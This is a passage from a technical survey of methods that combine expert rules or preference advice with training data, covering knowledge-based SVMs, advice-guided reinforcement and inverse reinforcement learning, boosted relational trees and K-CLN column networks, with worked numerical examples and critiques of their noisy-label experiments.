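One boundary that satisfies both rules has w_L = 0.4, w_T = 0 and γ = 1. A patient with no affected nodes scores −1, one with five scores 1, and the boundary lies at 2.5 nodes. The boundary also classifies patients whom neither rule covers, such as one with three affected nodes.

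This helps to explain the results on 110 patient records. The two rough rules covered only 32 of the patients and classified 22 of those correctly, or 69 per cent. Fung and colleagues put the rules' accuracy at 20 per cent because they counted the 78 uncovered patients as errors. A boundary derived from the rules alone classified 66.4 per cent of patients correctly, and an ordinary support vector machine trained on the records classified 66.2 per cent correctly. Adding the records to the rules brought no noticeable improvement, and neither source was accurate enough for a doctor to rely on.

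Fung and colleagues also tested the method on the promoter data, converting the 14 rules into 64 regions. The method made 5 errors in 106 examples, one more than KBANN, while a similar support vector machine without rules made 9. A difference of one error is too small to rank the two rule-based methods.

### How data override a rule

Real rules may contradict the data or each other, so Fung and colleagues allowed slack on the rules as well. Training minimises

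ν × (slack on the data) + μ × (slack on the rules) + Σ |w|.

The last term keeps the weights small, which widens the gap between the categories. Setting μ to 0 removes the effect of the rules, which corresponds to an advice weight α of 0, and setting ν to 0 removes the effect of the data, which corresponds to an α of 1.

To see how the two penalties trade off, suppose there is one measurement, x, whose weight is fixed at 1, and a rule that every case with x of at least 5 is positive. The score, x − γ, must be at least 1 at x = 5, the corner of the rule's region, so the rule is satisfied only if γ is at most 4. Now suppose n cases at x = 6 are labeled negative. Avoiding a penalty on them requires a γ of at least 7. Between 4 and 7, raising γ by 1 adds μ to the penalty for the rule and removes nν from the penalty for the data. The total penalty is therefore lowest at γ = 4 if μ is greater than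 nν, and at γ = 7 if μ is smaller. With μ = 100 and ν = 1, which Fung and colleagues used in an illustration, the lowest total is at γ = 4 with 99 negative cases and at γ = 7 with 101.

This is a weakness when noise is systematic. The rule adds one penalty, however many examples it covers, whereas every wrong label adds its own. If a clinic collects more records with the same error and leaves μ and ν unchanged, the errors eventually outweigh the rule, even if the rule is right. In the weighted likelihood, the advice term has an entry for every covered example, so it grows with the data. Fung and colleagues did adjust μ and ν for each task, by choosing the values that did best on examples held out from training. If those examples have the same wrong labels, this procedure favours values that make the model ignore the rule.

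*A Simple and Effective Method for Incorporating Advice into Kernel Methods*, by Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues, describes a simpler version that checks each rule only at the examples that rule covers, including unlabelled ones, and penalises each violation. But it divides the penalty by the number of covered examples, so a rule's total weight still doesn't grow with the data.

Maclin, Wild and colleagues tested the effect of wrong advice in *Refining Rules Incorporated into Knowledge-Based Support Vector Learners Via Successive Linear Programming* (2007). They generated examples with ten features, two of which determined the label: an example was positive if 3f₁ − 4f₂ + 0.5 was greater than 0. The good advice stated this rule. The bad advice lowered the threshold to −1, so it also labelled many negative examples as positive. With good advice, the method clearly beat a support vector machine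 without advice. With bad advice, it did only as well as that machine when the rule's main penalty could be set to zero. When the penalty could not be set to zero, it did worse, by a statistically significant margin from 100 training examples upwards.

Ignoring a bad rule also discards the parts of it that are right. Maclin, Wild and colleagues therefore let training move the rule's threshold, with a penalty for moving it, so that the rule's region could shrink to fit the data. In their 2007 test, the learned correction soon came close to the true value of 1, and the method then performed as well with bad advice as with good. All the labels in that test were correct, however. Systematically wrong labels could cause the same mechanism to move a correct threshold to a wrong place. *Advice Refinement in Knowledge-Based SVMs* (Kunapuli, Maclin and Shavlik, 2011) continued this work on improving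 advice during learning.

### From right answers to better options

Advice about actions is often hard to state in absolute terms, unlike a doctor's prediction that a patient's cancer will return. Many reinforcement learners choose an action by its Q value, the total reward they can expect if they take that action now. In earlier work, a person could advise a simulated footballer that the Q value of shooting was at least 1 when it was within 15 metres of the goal and had a wide enough angle past the goalkeeper, but few people would know whether 1 was the right number.

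Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues (2005), in *Giving Advice about Preferred Actions to Reinforcement Learners Via Knowledge-Based Kernel Regression*, replaced the number with a comparison, "PREFER Shoot TO Pass". Wherever the conditions hold, the constraint is

Q(preferred) − Q(non-preferred) ≥ β,

where β is the smallest acceptable gap, and slack again allows violations at a price. Suppose β is 0 and the learner estimates 0.4 for shooting and 0.7 for passing. The advice is violated by 0.3. Estimates of 0.8 and 0.7 would satisfy it, and so would 0.1 and 0, so experience still has to determine how good each action is.

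They tested this on BreakAway, a simulated game in which two attackers have ten seconds to score against a goalkeeper. Attackers who choose at random score in less than 3 per cent of games. After 25,000 games, learners with preference advice earned significantly more reward than learners with numerical advice or with none. The two forms of advice also differed in content, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of form. For example, the preference advice ranked shooting above all five other actions.

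The weight on the advice fell in proportion to exp(−games/2,500), to 37 per cent of its starting value after 2,500 games and less than 0.01 per cent after 25,000. The advantage at the end therefore probably came from the better play that the advice had produced earlier, with hardly any direct effect from the advice penalty. Like KBANN, this schedule suits tasks with reliable feedback, such as this game, which records every goal, but it would not stop persistently wrong feedback from overriding correct advice.

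### Learning from a flawed demonstrator

*Guiding Autonomous Agents to Better Behaviors through Human Advice* (Kunapuli, Odom and colleagues, 2013) uses preferences to deal with bad examples in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program watches somebody act and infers the rewards that would explain the behaviour. The standard method assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. Kunapuli and colleagues dropped this assumption and added advice from an expert, who may be the same person. For example, a driver may make mistakes while demonstrating but still be able to say afterwards what a good driver should do.

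Their program finds a reward r for every state, within fixed limits, that maximises

−Σ |r| + λₜ Σ ξᵢ + λₐ Σ ζⱼ.

The first term favours rewards of zero, which keeps the solution simple. In each state i, ξᵢ is the margin by which the demonstrated action beats the alternatives. In each state j with advice, ζⱼ is the margin by which preferred actions beat avoidable ones:

Q(j, preferred) − Q(j, avoidable) ≥ ζⱼ + δⱼ

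The expert can make a piece of advice stricter by raising δ or more lenient by lowering it. Similar constraints express preferences between states or between their immediate rewards. The weights λₜ and λₐ set the influence of the demonstrations and the advice, respectively, so their ratio serves as the advice weight.

The program allows ξᵢ to fall below zero, so advice can overrule a demonstrated action, but it requires ζⱼ to be zero or more. If δ is 0, as in all the main experiments, the demonstrations can reduce a preference to a tie but never reverse it, whatever the weights. Kunapuli and colleagues mention dropping the requirement on ζⱼ as an option when pieces of advice conflict.

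They first illustrated the method on a grid of 100 squares, where an agent has to get from one corner to the opposite one by moving north, east or north-east. The demonstrator moved at random, and the program inferred a reward of zero everywhere from these demonstrations alone. Adding nine preferences for moving north-east, one for each square on the diagonal before the goal, was enough to produce a sensible reward function. However, the random demonstrations contained no information about the goal, so the advice did not have to outweigh conflicting evidence, as it would have if the demonstrator had kept making the same mistake.

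The main tests used four simulated tasks.

| Task | States | Action preferences | State preferences | λₜ | Weight on advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wumpus World (avoiding pits on a grid) | 25 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Sailing | 51 | 23 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| Traffic signals | 256 | 45 | 2 | 100 (10 with state advice) | 1,000 |
| Driving | 400 | 37 | 2 | 100 | 10 |

Advice improved performance on all four tasks. In Wumpus World, agents without advice never reached the goal more than half the time, while agents with state preferences acted optimally after few demonstrations. In Sailing, agents without advice eventually caught up but needed more demonstrations. State preferences worked better than action preferences everywhere except in Driving. However, a single state preference can compare large groups of states, so the number of preferences understates how much advice the agents received.

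Kunapuli and colleagues then added errors to the demonstrations or the advice in Wumpus World and Driving. When the demonstrator chose 15 or 30 per cent of actions at random, the standard method without advice did badly. A separate test paired optimal demonstrations with advice in which 10 per cent of the states were either missing or wrong. Missing advice did little harm, since the program could recover some of it from the demonstrations. Wrong advice did more harm, which fits a formulation in which demonstrations cannot reverse a preference.

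Advice was especially useful in states that the demonstrations never reached. A competent demonstrator stays away from disasters, so a program that learns only from demonstrations gets no evidence about how to act near them. More demonstrations by the same person wouldn't fill this gap, but an expert can state which actions to avoid.

Kunapuli and colleagues varied both weights from 1/32 to 32 on the 100-square grid, with 30 per cent of the demonstrated actions random and the advice correct. Very small values produced useless rewards, but the agent's behaviour hardly changed between about 0.5 and 8. They called these observations very preliminary. Choosing the weights was also easy in this test, because random mistakes don't favour any particular wrong route, so the demonstrations and the advice still pointed towards the same goal. The balance between demonstrations and advice becomes decisive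 when the demonstrator makes the same mistake every time, like the drivers who roll through stop signs.

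## 2015 to 2018: preference rules in a weighted likelihood

In 2015, Odom and colleagues published a method designed for cases where nobody can rely on the labels to correct the rules, such as when drivers always roll through stop signs. The method therefore puts the rules into the training objective, where they influence every step alongside the labels.

### A sum of trees

The method's model is a sum of decision trees, not a neural network. Training adds the trees one at a time, a technique known as functional gradient boosting. Each possible label is a separate yes-or-no question, such as whether actor a has worked under director d. The trees' outputs add up to a score s, which the logistic function turns into a probability P.

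Suppose every score starts at 0, so every probability is 0.5. For each training example, the program computes the gradient, which is the indicator minus the probability: +0.5 if the label is yes and −0.5 if it is no. It then builds a tree that predicts these gradients from facts about the examples. If ten actor–director pairs end up in the same leaf, six labelled yes and four no, their average gradient is 0.1. The leaf adds 0.1 to their scores, and their probability rises to about 0.525. The program recomputes the gradients, fits a second tree to them, and so on. If later trees keep these pairs together, their probability approaches 0.6, the share of yes labels among them.

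The trees are relational, meaning that a branch can test whether some linked object exists, such as a film on which both a and d worked. KBANN could not handle rules with variables like these. Here the expert writes advice in the same logical language as the trees. Each rule has three parts: a condition, a preferred label and an avoided label. One of the paper's examples has the condition

actor(a) ∧ director(d) ∧ movie(m, a) ∧ movie(m, d) ⇒ label(a, d)

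with "worked under" as the preferred label and "did not work under" as the avoided one.

The objective can also be used to train neural networks because its gradient is taken with respect to the model's score, however the model computes that score. Boosting fits the next tree to this gradient, while a network can backpropagate it through its layers. Das and colleagues used the approach in a deep network, K-CLN, in 2019.

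### A cost for going against the rules

The ordinary likelihood of a label y, with score s_y, is its softmax probability. For a yes-or-no question there are only two scores, s for yes and 0 for no. Odom and colleagues added a cost c to each score in the denominator, an idea they adapted from Kevin Gimpel and Noah Smith:

log [ exp(s_y) / Σₖ exp(sₖ + c) ]

A positive cost makes the denominator larger and lowers the objective. The cost they chose is

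c = −λ s (n₊ − n₋)

where n₊ is the number of rules that prefer the label for this example, n₋ is the number that avoid it, and λ sets the strength of the advice. If one rule favours the label and λ is 1, a score of 2 gives a cost of −2, which raises the objective. A score of −2 gives a cost of 2, which lowers it.

The cost is the same in every term of the sum, so exp(c) comes out as a common factor and its logarithm is just c. The objective for one example becomes

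log P(y | x) − c = log P(y | x) + λ s (n₊ − n₋).

The first term is the data likelihood, and its slope with respect to s is I − P, the indicator minus the probability. The second term has a slope of λ(n₊ − n₋). Multiplying both by 1 − α, and setting λ to α / (1 − α), gives the gradient in its final form:

(1 − α)(I − P) + α(n₊ − n₋)

The multiplication changes the size of the training steps but not their direction. Here α is the weight on the advice, as it is in the paper's Algorithm 1 but not in its derivation.

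In the advice half of the 2015 gradient, the push from a single rule stays at 1 however confident the model already is. An advice likelihood subtracts the preferred label's probability, so its push shrinks as that probability rises. The 2015 push also continues after the preferred label overtakes the avoided one, although the expert asked only for that ordering. In Maclin and Shavlik's preference advice for the simulated footballers, the penalty stopped at that point.

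This has a large effect on the probabilities. Suppose 60 per cent of the labels in some group are yes, and one rule favours yes. With α at 0.25, the two halves of the gradient balance at a probability of 0.93 instead of 0.6. With α at 0.5 or more, they never balance, even if every label in the group is no, so the rule overrides the labels whether it is right or wrong. The score would rise forever if the program kept adding trees, but in practice the user sets the number of trees. Odom and colleagues left a theoretical account of their gradient to future work.

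### When two rules disagree

The paper illustrates conflicting advice with film genres. One rule prefers action to horror if Michael Bay worked on the film, and another prefers comedy to action if Will Arnett did. Only the Bay rule applies to *Transformers*, but both apply to the newer *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles*. Suppose the data label the second film as action and the model starts with a probability of 0.5 for each genre. The first training step then has these gradients:

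| Genre | I − P | Rules for minus rules against | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | +0.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 | +0.375 | +0.25 | +0.125 |
| Comedy | −0.5 | 1 − 0 = +1 | −0.125 | +0.25 | +0.625 |
| Horror | −0.5 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −0.625 | −0.75 | −0.875 |

The rules cancel out only for action, the only genre on which they conflict. The Arnett rule still favors comedy, no other rule opposes it, and at an α of 0.75 comedy ranks above the label in the data.

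Because the advice term counts rules, it also depends on how the expert phrases them. Stating one idea as three overlapping rules triples its weight. Odom and Natarajan's 2018 driving example has this problem. One rule is to move right, instead of staying in lane, when a faster car is on the right. The other is to move left or stay, instead of moving right, when the police have stopped a car on the right. When both conditions hold, their table counts one rule for moving right and one against, for a total of 0. But they write that a rule with several labels becomes a separate rule for every pair of preferred and avoided labels. That would put two rules against moving right and make the total −1.

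### Tests with damaged labels

Odom and colleagues compared three ways of training the same kind of model: without advice, with advice as the first tree followed by ordinary boosting, and with advice in the gradient at every step. The second method, like KBANN, starts from the advice and refines it by training on data.

The first task was to label regions in microscope images of the fruit fly nerve cord as membrane, mitochondria (structures inside the cell), other cell interior or space outside the cell. The images came from a stack of thin layers. In each of four splits, the models were trained on three layers and tested on two others, ten layers away. Odom and colleagues added errors to the membrane labels to imitate natural mistakes in segmentation, such as missing very small regions. They then wrote advice for the same part of the data. One rule made "membrane" the preferred label for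 regions with many neighbours and with neither a small perimeter nor a particular colour.

The driving task used a simulated five-lane highway, where the driver could stay in lane, move left or move right. The training data were 10,000 decisions by a demonstrator who chose a worse action in certain situations, for example by always driving in the left lane. The test data were 10,000 decisions by a driver who drove correctly. The advice was to stay in the current lane unless there were cars ahead.

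| Task | No advice | Advice as first tree | Advice at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit-fly images, all features | 69.3% | 91.6% | 99.1% |
| Fruit-fly images, no information on neighbouring regions | 68.6% | 68.8% | 97.0% |
| Driving | 52.5% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

In driving, using the advice as the first tree made no difference because later trees undid it. Suppose the first tree gives "stay" a probability of 0.9 whenever the road ahead is clear, but the demonstrator stays in only 10 per cent of those situations. The average gradient is then 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the next tree lowers the score by 0.8. The probability drops to 0.80 after one more tree, 0.67 after two, 0.53 after three and 0.42 after four. From then on the model copies the demonstrator's mistake. If the advice stays in the gradient with an α of 0.5, the average gradient in the same situation is 0.5 × (−0.8) + 0.5 = +0.1, so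 the score rises.

It is less clear why the first tree helped so much in one version of the fruit-fly task. Those models had only five trees, so training may have ended before the data could undo all the advice. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the version without neighbour information also had five trees and gained almost nothing.

These improvements are very large, but the test conditions were very favourable to advice. The same people damaged the labels and wrote the rules, and the rules covered the damaged part of the data. High accuracy was also easier to reach on the fruit-fly images because most regions were membrane, the label preferred in the advice.

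A second fruit-fly experiment shows that overall accuracy can mislead. The task was to find mitochondria, but the labels recorded only whether a region was inside or outside a cell. For the model with all features, advice at every step raised overall accuracy from 91.6 to 99.4 per cent but lowered accuracy on mitochondria from 79.7 to 75.2 per cent. The reported figures imply that mitochondria made up about 1 per cent of the regions or less, so a program that always answered "not mitochondria" would score about 99 per cent overall. Using the advice as the first tree gave the best accuracy on mitochondria, 86.3 per cent. But without neighbour information, advice at every step raised accuracy on mitochondria from 73.0 to 83.6 per cent.

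In the last experiment, the program randomly corrupted 5, 10 or 25 per cent of the positive examples. The task was to work out from film data who had worked under whom, given a rule that people work under others on the same film.

| Noise | No advice | Advice at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55.5% | 84.5% |
| 10% | 55.9% | 81.0% |
| 25% | 57.6% | 75.9% |

Odom and colleagues concluded that advice also helps with random noise. But the model without advice did no worse at 25 per cent noise than at 5 per cent, so the added errors did not cause its poor performance. The rule covered most of the training examples and probably supplied something that this model failed to learn at any noise level. The benefit of advice also shrank as noise increased, from 29 percentage points to 18.

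### Good advice at any reasonable weight

In their experiments, Odom and colleagues found that any α from 0.25 to 0.75 worked well, though they gave no figures for the different values. The range is symmetrical, so it is the same whether α is the weight on the data or on the advice. The model tends to ignore the advice when the advice has less weight than this, and relies on it too much when it has more. Phillip Odom's instructions for BoostSRL, a software package that includes the method, give a default of 0.5. At that setting, a single unopposed rule outweighs any number of contrary labels on the examples it covers.

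This tolerance is easy to understand when the advice is right, because too much weight on a correct rule does little harm to the predicted labels, but it provides no evidence about wrong rules. The 2015 paper leaves the effect of α with noisy advice for future study. In a companion paper, *Learning Probabilistic Logic Models with Human Advice*, Odom, Khot and Natarajan (2015) note that even a well-meaning expert may over-generalise or forget an important exception. They suggest that a program might refine such advice and that each rule could have its own α. They write that choosing the values is "not straightforward", because the best value for one rule depends on the quality of the data, that rule and all the other rules.

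### More kinds of advice

Odom and Natarajan extended the method in 2018 by adding two weights, β₊ for rules that prefer a label and β₋ for rules that avoid it. The advice part of the gradient becomes α(β₊n₊ − β₋n₋). Setting both weights to 1 gives the 2015 version.

They used these weights for class imbalance, which affects nearly all data about relationships. Most professors do not advise most students, so a model that predicts no for every pair is almost always right. An expert who considers a missed relationship worse than a false alarm can give advice that raises the probability of yes. With β₊ at 4 and β₋ at 0, the share of true cases that the model missed fell from 48 to 2 per cent on a dataset of publications, from 50 to 0 per cent on one of university web pages, and from 35 to 9 per cent on one of heart attacks. On a fourth dataset, of professors and students, the share rose from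 0.6 to 1.7 per cent. A method that Shuo Yang and colleagues had built for this purpose in 2014 missed no true cases on any of the four.

Advice had much less effect on how the model ranked the cases. A weighted measure of ranking quality fell from 0.723 to 0.717 on the publications and from 0.489 to 0.469 on the web pages, and rose slightly on the other two datasets. The advice seems mainly to have made the model more likely to answer yes.

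These tests set α to 0.9, but it is unclear whether α multiplies the data or the advice, and the difference is large. If α multiplies the data, each rule pushes with a force of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, against at most 0.9 from a label. If it multiplies the advice, each rule pushes with a force of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, against at most 0.1 from a label.

Counting rules also gives a simple way to express monotonicity. If the advice is that more comedians make a film more likely to be a comedy, n₊ increases with the number of comedians, so a film with three gets three times the push towards comedy of a film with one. Abu-Mostafa's monotonicity hint compared two outputs and had no effect once they were in the right order, whereas this graded version raises the scores directly. Odom and Natarajan tested it on artificial patients whose risk of a heart attack rose with cholesterol. With 50 training examples, accuracy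 on 5,000 test examples was 64.0 per cent without advice, 74.9 per cent with a plain preference rule and 82.0 per cent with the graded version.

Their final addition was privileged information, meaning facts available during training but not when the model makes predictions. The program trains a second model that can use these facts, then pulls the main model's probabilities towards the second model's. If the main model gives a football team a 0.4 chance of winning and the second model gives it 0.8, the extra push is 0.4α. This push disappears when the two models agree, unlike the push from a preference rule.

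In the football test, the privileged facts were the points scored, in multiples of seven, and which team had lost the ball more often. The models trained on home games from three NFL seasons and predicted the winners of all games in the next three seasons. Privileged information improved the predictions for 18 of 31 teams, which could easily be chance. When the models trained on a whole division's games, it improved the predictions for six of the eight divisions.

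In this version the program sets α itself, in proportion to the share of training examples where the second model gives the recorded label at least as high a probability as the main model does. This is reasonable if the labels are mostly right. If they contain systematic errors, however, a second model gets less weight for predicting the correct labels.

None of the 2018 experiments varied α or used deliberately wrong advice. Odom and Natarajan listed noisy advice as future work, as the first paper had three years earlier.

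### Asking for advice

All these methods need an expert who knows in advance which rules will be useful, and therefore roughly where the data are wrong. In *Actively Interacting with Experts*, Odom and Natarajan (2016) let the program choose the questions. It first trains a model on the noisy data alone and measures how uncertain the model is about each training example. It then searches for logical conditions that pick out groups of uncertain examples and shows the best ones to the expert, who names preferred and avoided labels or declines to answer. The program turns the answers into preference rules and trains again with both rules and data.

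Odom and Natarajan acted as the expert themselves. On most of the datasets with systematic noise, answers to the program's questions improved accuracy immediately, while answers to random questions improved it slowly or not at all. A random question in the highway task might be what to do when there are cars to the left, to the right and in front, a situation that rarely happens and has no obvious answer.

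With random noise, random questions sometimes did harm. On the university web pages, they produced a worse model than the data alone. Odom and Natarajan use the question of whether a professor advises a student to explain how this can happen. An expert may well say yes, which is a sensible answer since professors do advise students. But the question is too broad, so the resulting rule covers every possible professor-student pair, and nearly all of those pairs are unrelated. This is probably the closest that these early papers came to testing bad advice.

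Choosing questions by uncertainty can miss systematic noise, because the model may not be uncertain about the affected cases. Odom and colleagues had described this weakness the year before. If 99.5 per cent of drivers roll through a stop sign, a model trained on their behaviour will predict with near certainty that rolling through is right. The entropy of that prediction is about 0.05 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split, so a program that starts with its most uncertain cases would ask about stop signs last. The good results with systematic noise suggest that the errors in those datasets still left the model somewhat uncertain.

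Another way to help the expert is to suggest whole rules. Odom, Kumaraswamy and colleagues do this in *Learning through Advice-Seeking via Transfer* by translating rules from one subject to another. For example, the rule that students write papers with their advisors becomes a rule that actors work on films with the people they work under. The translated rule also covers pairs of actors, so an expert might add that the second person must be a director. Such corrections improved the results on three of five datasets with 20 per cent random noise. But the program selects the candidate rules that best fit the training labels, so a systematic error in those labels could eliminate the rule that would have corrected it.

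### Rules written before the data

Yan, Odom and Natarajan (2023), in *Knowledge-based Refinement of Scientific Publication Knowledge Graphs*, wrote their rules before looking at the training data, which avoided one of the main weaknesses of the 2015 tests. They used the same type of boosted trees to decide which person wrote which paper in seven collections of publications. Under the rules, two papers have the same author if they share an author name, an affiliation or a venue, or if citations link them. All of these rules are fallible, especially the venue rule, since a journal publishes many people's work.

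They also stopped counting how many rules each pair of a person and a paper satisfied. The advice signal was 1 if the pair satisfied any rule and 0 otherwise. They gave no advice against any pair because they found it hard to think of natural rules of that kind.

To simulate noise, they flipped the labels of half the true pairs and a quarter of the false ones. There were twice as many false pairs as true ones, so after flipping, only about half the pairs labelled true really were. In a separate test, they removed the same shares of labels instead of flipping them. They trained the models on four collections and used a fifth to choose the advice weight, which was 0.75 for flipped labels and 0.60 for missing ones. They tested the models on the remaining two collections. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, the chance that a model ranks a random true pair above a random false one,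 so guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Flipped labels | Missing labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trees without advice | 0.614 | 0.818 |
| Trees with advice | 0.724 | 0.848 |
| Neural network without advice | 0.657 | 0.657 |

Advice helped more when labels were wrong than when they were missing. It also changed the rules the trees learned. With flipped labels and no advice, one of the top rules was that a person wrote a paper if the paper cites something and has a co-author, which doesn't depend on who the person is. With advice, the top rules were sensible, and one that Yan and colleagues had not supplied was that papers with a co-author in common have the same author.

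The improvement from 0.614 to 0.724 is useful but well short of the near-perfect results of 2015. This result is probably a better guide to what general, imperfect rules can do, but the noise was random, so the study doesn't show how well such rules would work when errors are systematic. The advice weight also had to be chosen more carefully. On two collections with missing labels, performance varied little between weights of 0.25 and 0.75, as in the earlier finding. But when Yan and colleagues trained on each collection separately with a fixed weight of 0.5, advice made the results worse on some of them.

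## Preference rules in a deep network, 2019 to 2021

Natarajan, who worked on the 2015 method for decision trees, applied the same idea to deep networks with Das, Dhami, Yu and Kunapuli. They published the resulting method, K-CLN, in three versions. The April 2019 version has the fullest account of the training algorithm. The June 2019 version, a workshop paper, covers two datasets instead of four and leaves out the proofs. The January 2021 version, a peer-reviewed conference paper, gives the proofs in more detail. The rules, equations and algorithm hardly changed between versions.

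K-CLN is meant for systematic noise, but Das and colleagues use the term more broadly than Odom and Natarajan did. In their example, a program has to find articles about carcinoid metastasis, the spread of a slow-growing tumour. A citation parser has missed some important citations, and some abstracts contain too little information. These are errors in the network's inputs, whereas rolling through stop signs is an error in the labels. Input errors can also prevent the advice from applying. If the parser misses a citation of an article on obesity, the citing article no longer meets the conditions of the obesity rule.

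Other methods for training on bad labels usually try to model the noise, for instance by estimating how often one label replaces another. Das and colleagues considered this impossible for systematic noise and relied on an expert's rules instead.

### Column networks

K-CLN adds rules to the column network, which Pham, Tran and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Column Networks for Collective Classification*. The network classifies linked examples, such as articles that cite one another. Each article gets its own column, a small stack of layers that takes in 500 measurements of the article's words and ends in a softmax that produces the label probabilities. All the columns use the same weights, so the number of parameters does not grow with the number of articles.

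At each layer, a column combines its own values from the layer below with the average of its neighbours' values from that layer. Pham and colleagues call this average the context:

cᵢᵣ = average of hⱼ over all neighbours j of article i through relation r

new hᵢ = g(b + W hᵢ + (1/z) Σᵣ Vᵣ cᵢᵣ)

Here hᵢ is the list of values in article i's column at the layer below. W holds the weights for the article's own values, Vᵣ holds the weights for its neighbours through relation r, and b is a bias. The constant z keeps the neighbours' contribution from growing too large. The function g is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

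In a small example with three articles, B cites A and C cites B. For simplicity, citations are links in both directions and each column has a single value per layer. W is 0.5, V and z are 1, and b is 0. The inputs measure how much each article is about obesity, with 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. B's neighbours are A and C, so its context is (2 + 0) / 2 = 1, and its value in the first layer is 0.5 × 1 + 1 = 1.5.

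| Article | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| B | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 |

C has no direct link to A. If A's input were 0 instead of 2, C would still have a value of 1 in the first layer, but its value in the second would drop from 2 to 1, because A's input reaches C through B. With ten layers, an article's column can use information from articles up to ten citations away.

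Most of the networks that Pham and colleagues tested also had highway layers, which mix each newly computed value with the old one in a proportion that the network learns. This mixing makes very deep networks easier to train. The networks with highway layers used the same weights in every layer and every column, so adding layers did not add parameters.

On the diabetes articles, the best column networks had a micro-F1 score of 89.8 per cent, which is the same as accuracy when each article has one label. A highway network that ignored citations scored 87.9 per cent. Most of the information was therefore in the words, and the citations added about two percentage points. Pham and colleagues describe the third label as experimental diabetes, not as "neither type".

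### From rules to masks

Das and colleagues argue that an expert should not have to write numerical constraints or a modified loss function, because doctors know medicine and not machine learning. The expert writes preference rules like the one about obesity. For the carcinoid task, an example is

HasWord(a, "AI") ∧ HasWord(b, "domain") ∧ Cites(b, a) ⇒ label(b, irrelevant) ↑

An article that cites AI work and contains the word "domain" is probably an AI article that uses carcinoid metastasis only as a test case. The expert can also replace a variable with a particular article, which limits the rule to that article's neighbours.

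Before training, a program finds which articles a rule covers. It treats the rule's conditions as a small pattern of articles, words and links, and searches the citation network for matches. For example, if article A contains the words "fat" and "obese" and article B cites A, the obesity rule covers B. The rule covers article C, which cites B, only if B also contains both words.

The program records its findings in three masks, which are tables of zeros and ones. The sizes below are for the diabetes data.

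| Mask | Rows and columns | Entries | What a 1 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity mask | articles × words | 9.9 million | A rule affects this word in this article |
| Context mask | articles × articles | 389 million | A rule affects the link between these two articles |
| Label mask | articles × labels | 59,151 | A rule prefers this label for this article |

For the obesity rule, the context mask has a 1 for the link from B to A, and the label mask has a 1 for B and type 2. The entity mask is harder to fill in because the words "fat" and "obese" belong to A, but the preferred label belongs to B. The published algorithm uses the same index, i, for the article with the affected word, the one with the affected link and the one with the preferred label. Read literally, the algorithm would mark the words in B's row, even though the rule has no condition on B's words. If it marked them in A's row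 instead, it would need an advice gradient for A, which may have no preferred label.

The masks also cannot record a label to avoid. A rule may have a downward arrow, but the algorithm stores only the preferred label. The 2015 method, by contrast, subtracted the rules against a label from the rules for it.

### One vote per article

Several rules can cover the same article, and Das and colleagues settle disagreements by majority vote. If two rules prefer type 2 for article B and one prefers type 1, the advice for B is type 2. The size of the majority does not affect the advice gradient, so ten rules that agree have the same effect as one. This partly fixes a problem with the 2015 gradient, in which writing one idea as three overlapping rules tripled its effect. But the three rules would still outvote two independent rules that disagreed with them.

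If the vote is a tie, the program uses the label in the data as the advice, so that label gets the full weight of both terms in the objective. Suppose an article is wrongly labelled type 1, and one rule prefers type 1 while another correctly prefers type 2. Because the rules tie, the advice also supports the wrong label. The program can't break ties this way for an article without a known label, such as one in a test set.

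The masks don't contain enough information to determine the result of the vote, because the algorithm writes a 1 for each preferred label, however many rules prefer it. After two rules for type 2 and one for type 1, B's row in the label mask contains a 1 under both labels. A working program must therefore count the votes in a separate step, which the algorithm leaves out.

### The two propositions

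When every covered article has a single preferred label, a, the advice likelihood is the probability the network gives to that label. By Proposition 1, the gradient of its logarithm is the usual indicator minus probability, with the rule's label in place of the one in the data.

Das and colleagues also give the gradient for a squared error, which is 2(a − P)(1 − P)P, where P is the predicted probability and a is 1. They regard it as another function of the difference between the advised and predicted values. But it differs greatly from the likelihood's gradient when the network is confident in a prediction that contradicts the rule. If the preferred label has a probability of 0.01, the gradient is 0.99 for the likelihood and about 0.02 for the squared error. Towell and Shavlik had replaced squared error in KBANN for the same reason.

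Proposition 2 gives the gradient of the weighted objective. For one covered article with the label y in the data, that objective is

J = (1 − α) log P(y) + α log P(a)

To find its gradient, take the score of any label k and write [k = y] for an indicator that is 1 if k is the label in the data and 0 otherwise. Applying the indicator-minus-probability rule to each term gives

(1 − α)([k = y] − pₖ) + α([k = a] − pₖ)

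The probability pₖ appears twice, with weights of 1 − α and α, which add up to 1. The gradient therefore simplifies to

(1 − α)[k = y] + α[k = a] − pₖ

Training on this objective is the same as training on a label split between the data and the rule. If article B is labelled type 1 in the data, the rule prefers type 2 and α is 0.25, the network learns from B as if its label were 75 per cent type 1 and 25 per cent type 2. When the data and the rule agree on an article, α has no effect on it.

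The proof in the 2021 version by Das and colleagues reaches the right gradient but changes a sign on the way. It starts from the cross-entropy, which has a minus sign because training minimises it. It then drops the minus sign and the sum over examples, and adds the advice term with a plus sign. This works if training maximises the result. Minimising the original cross-entropy plus the advice term as printed would train the network to go against the rules.

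### What the gates do

The program does not feed the advice gradient into the network's scores, as boosting did in 2015. It uses the gradient to compute a gate, a number that multiplies the inputs to the hidden units of covered articles:

Γ = exp(α × advice gradient)

new hᵢ = g(b + W hᵢ Γᵢ + (1/z) Σᵣ Vᵣ cᵢᵣ Γᵢᵣ)

The first gate, Γᵢ, acts on the article's own values, and the second, Γᵢᵣ, acts on the average of its neighbours. If no rule covers an article, its gates are 1 and have no effect. For a covered article, the gate's size depends on α and on the probability the network already gives the preferred label.

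| Probability of preferred label | Advice gradient | Gate, α = 0.2 | Gate, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.21 | 2.59 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.15 | 2.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.08 | 1.49 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.01 | 1.05 |

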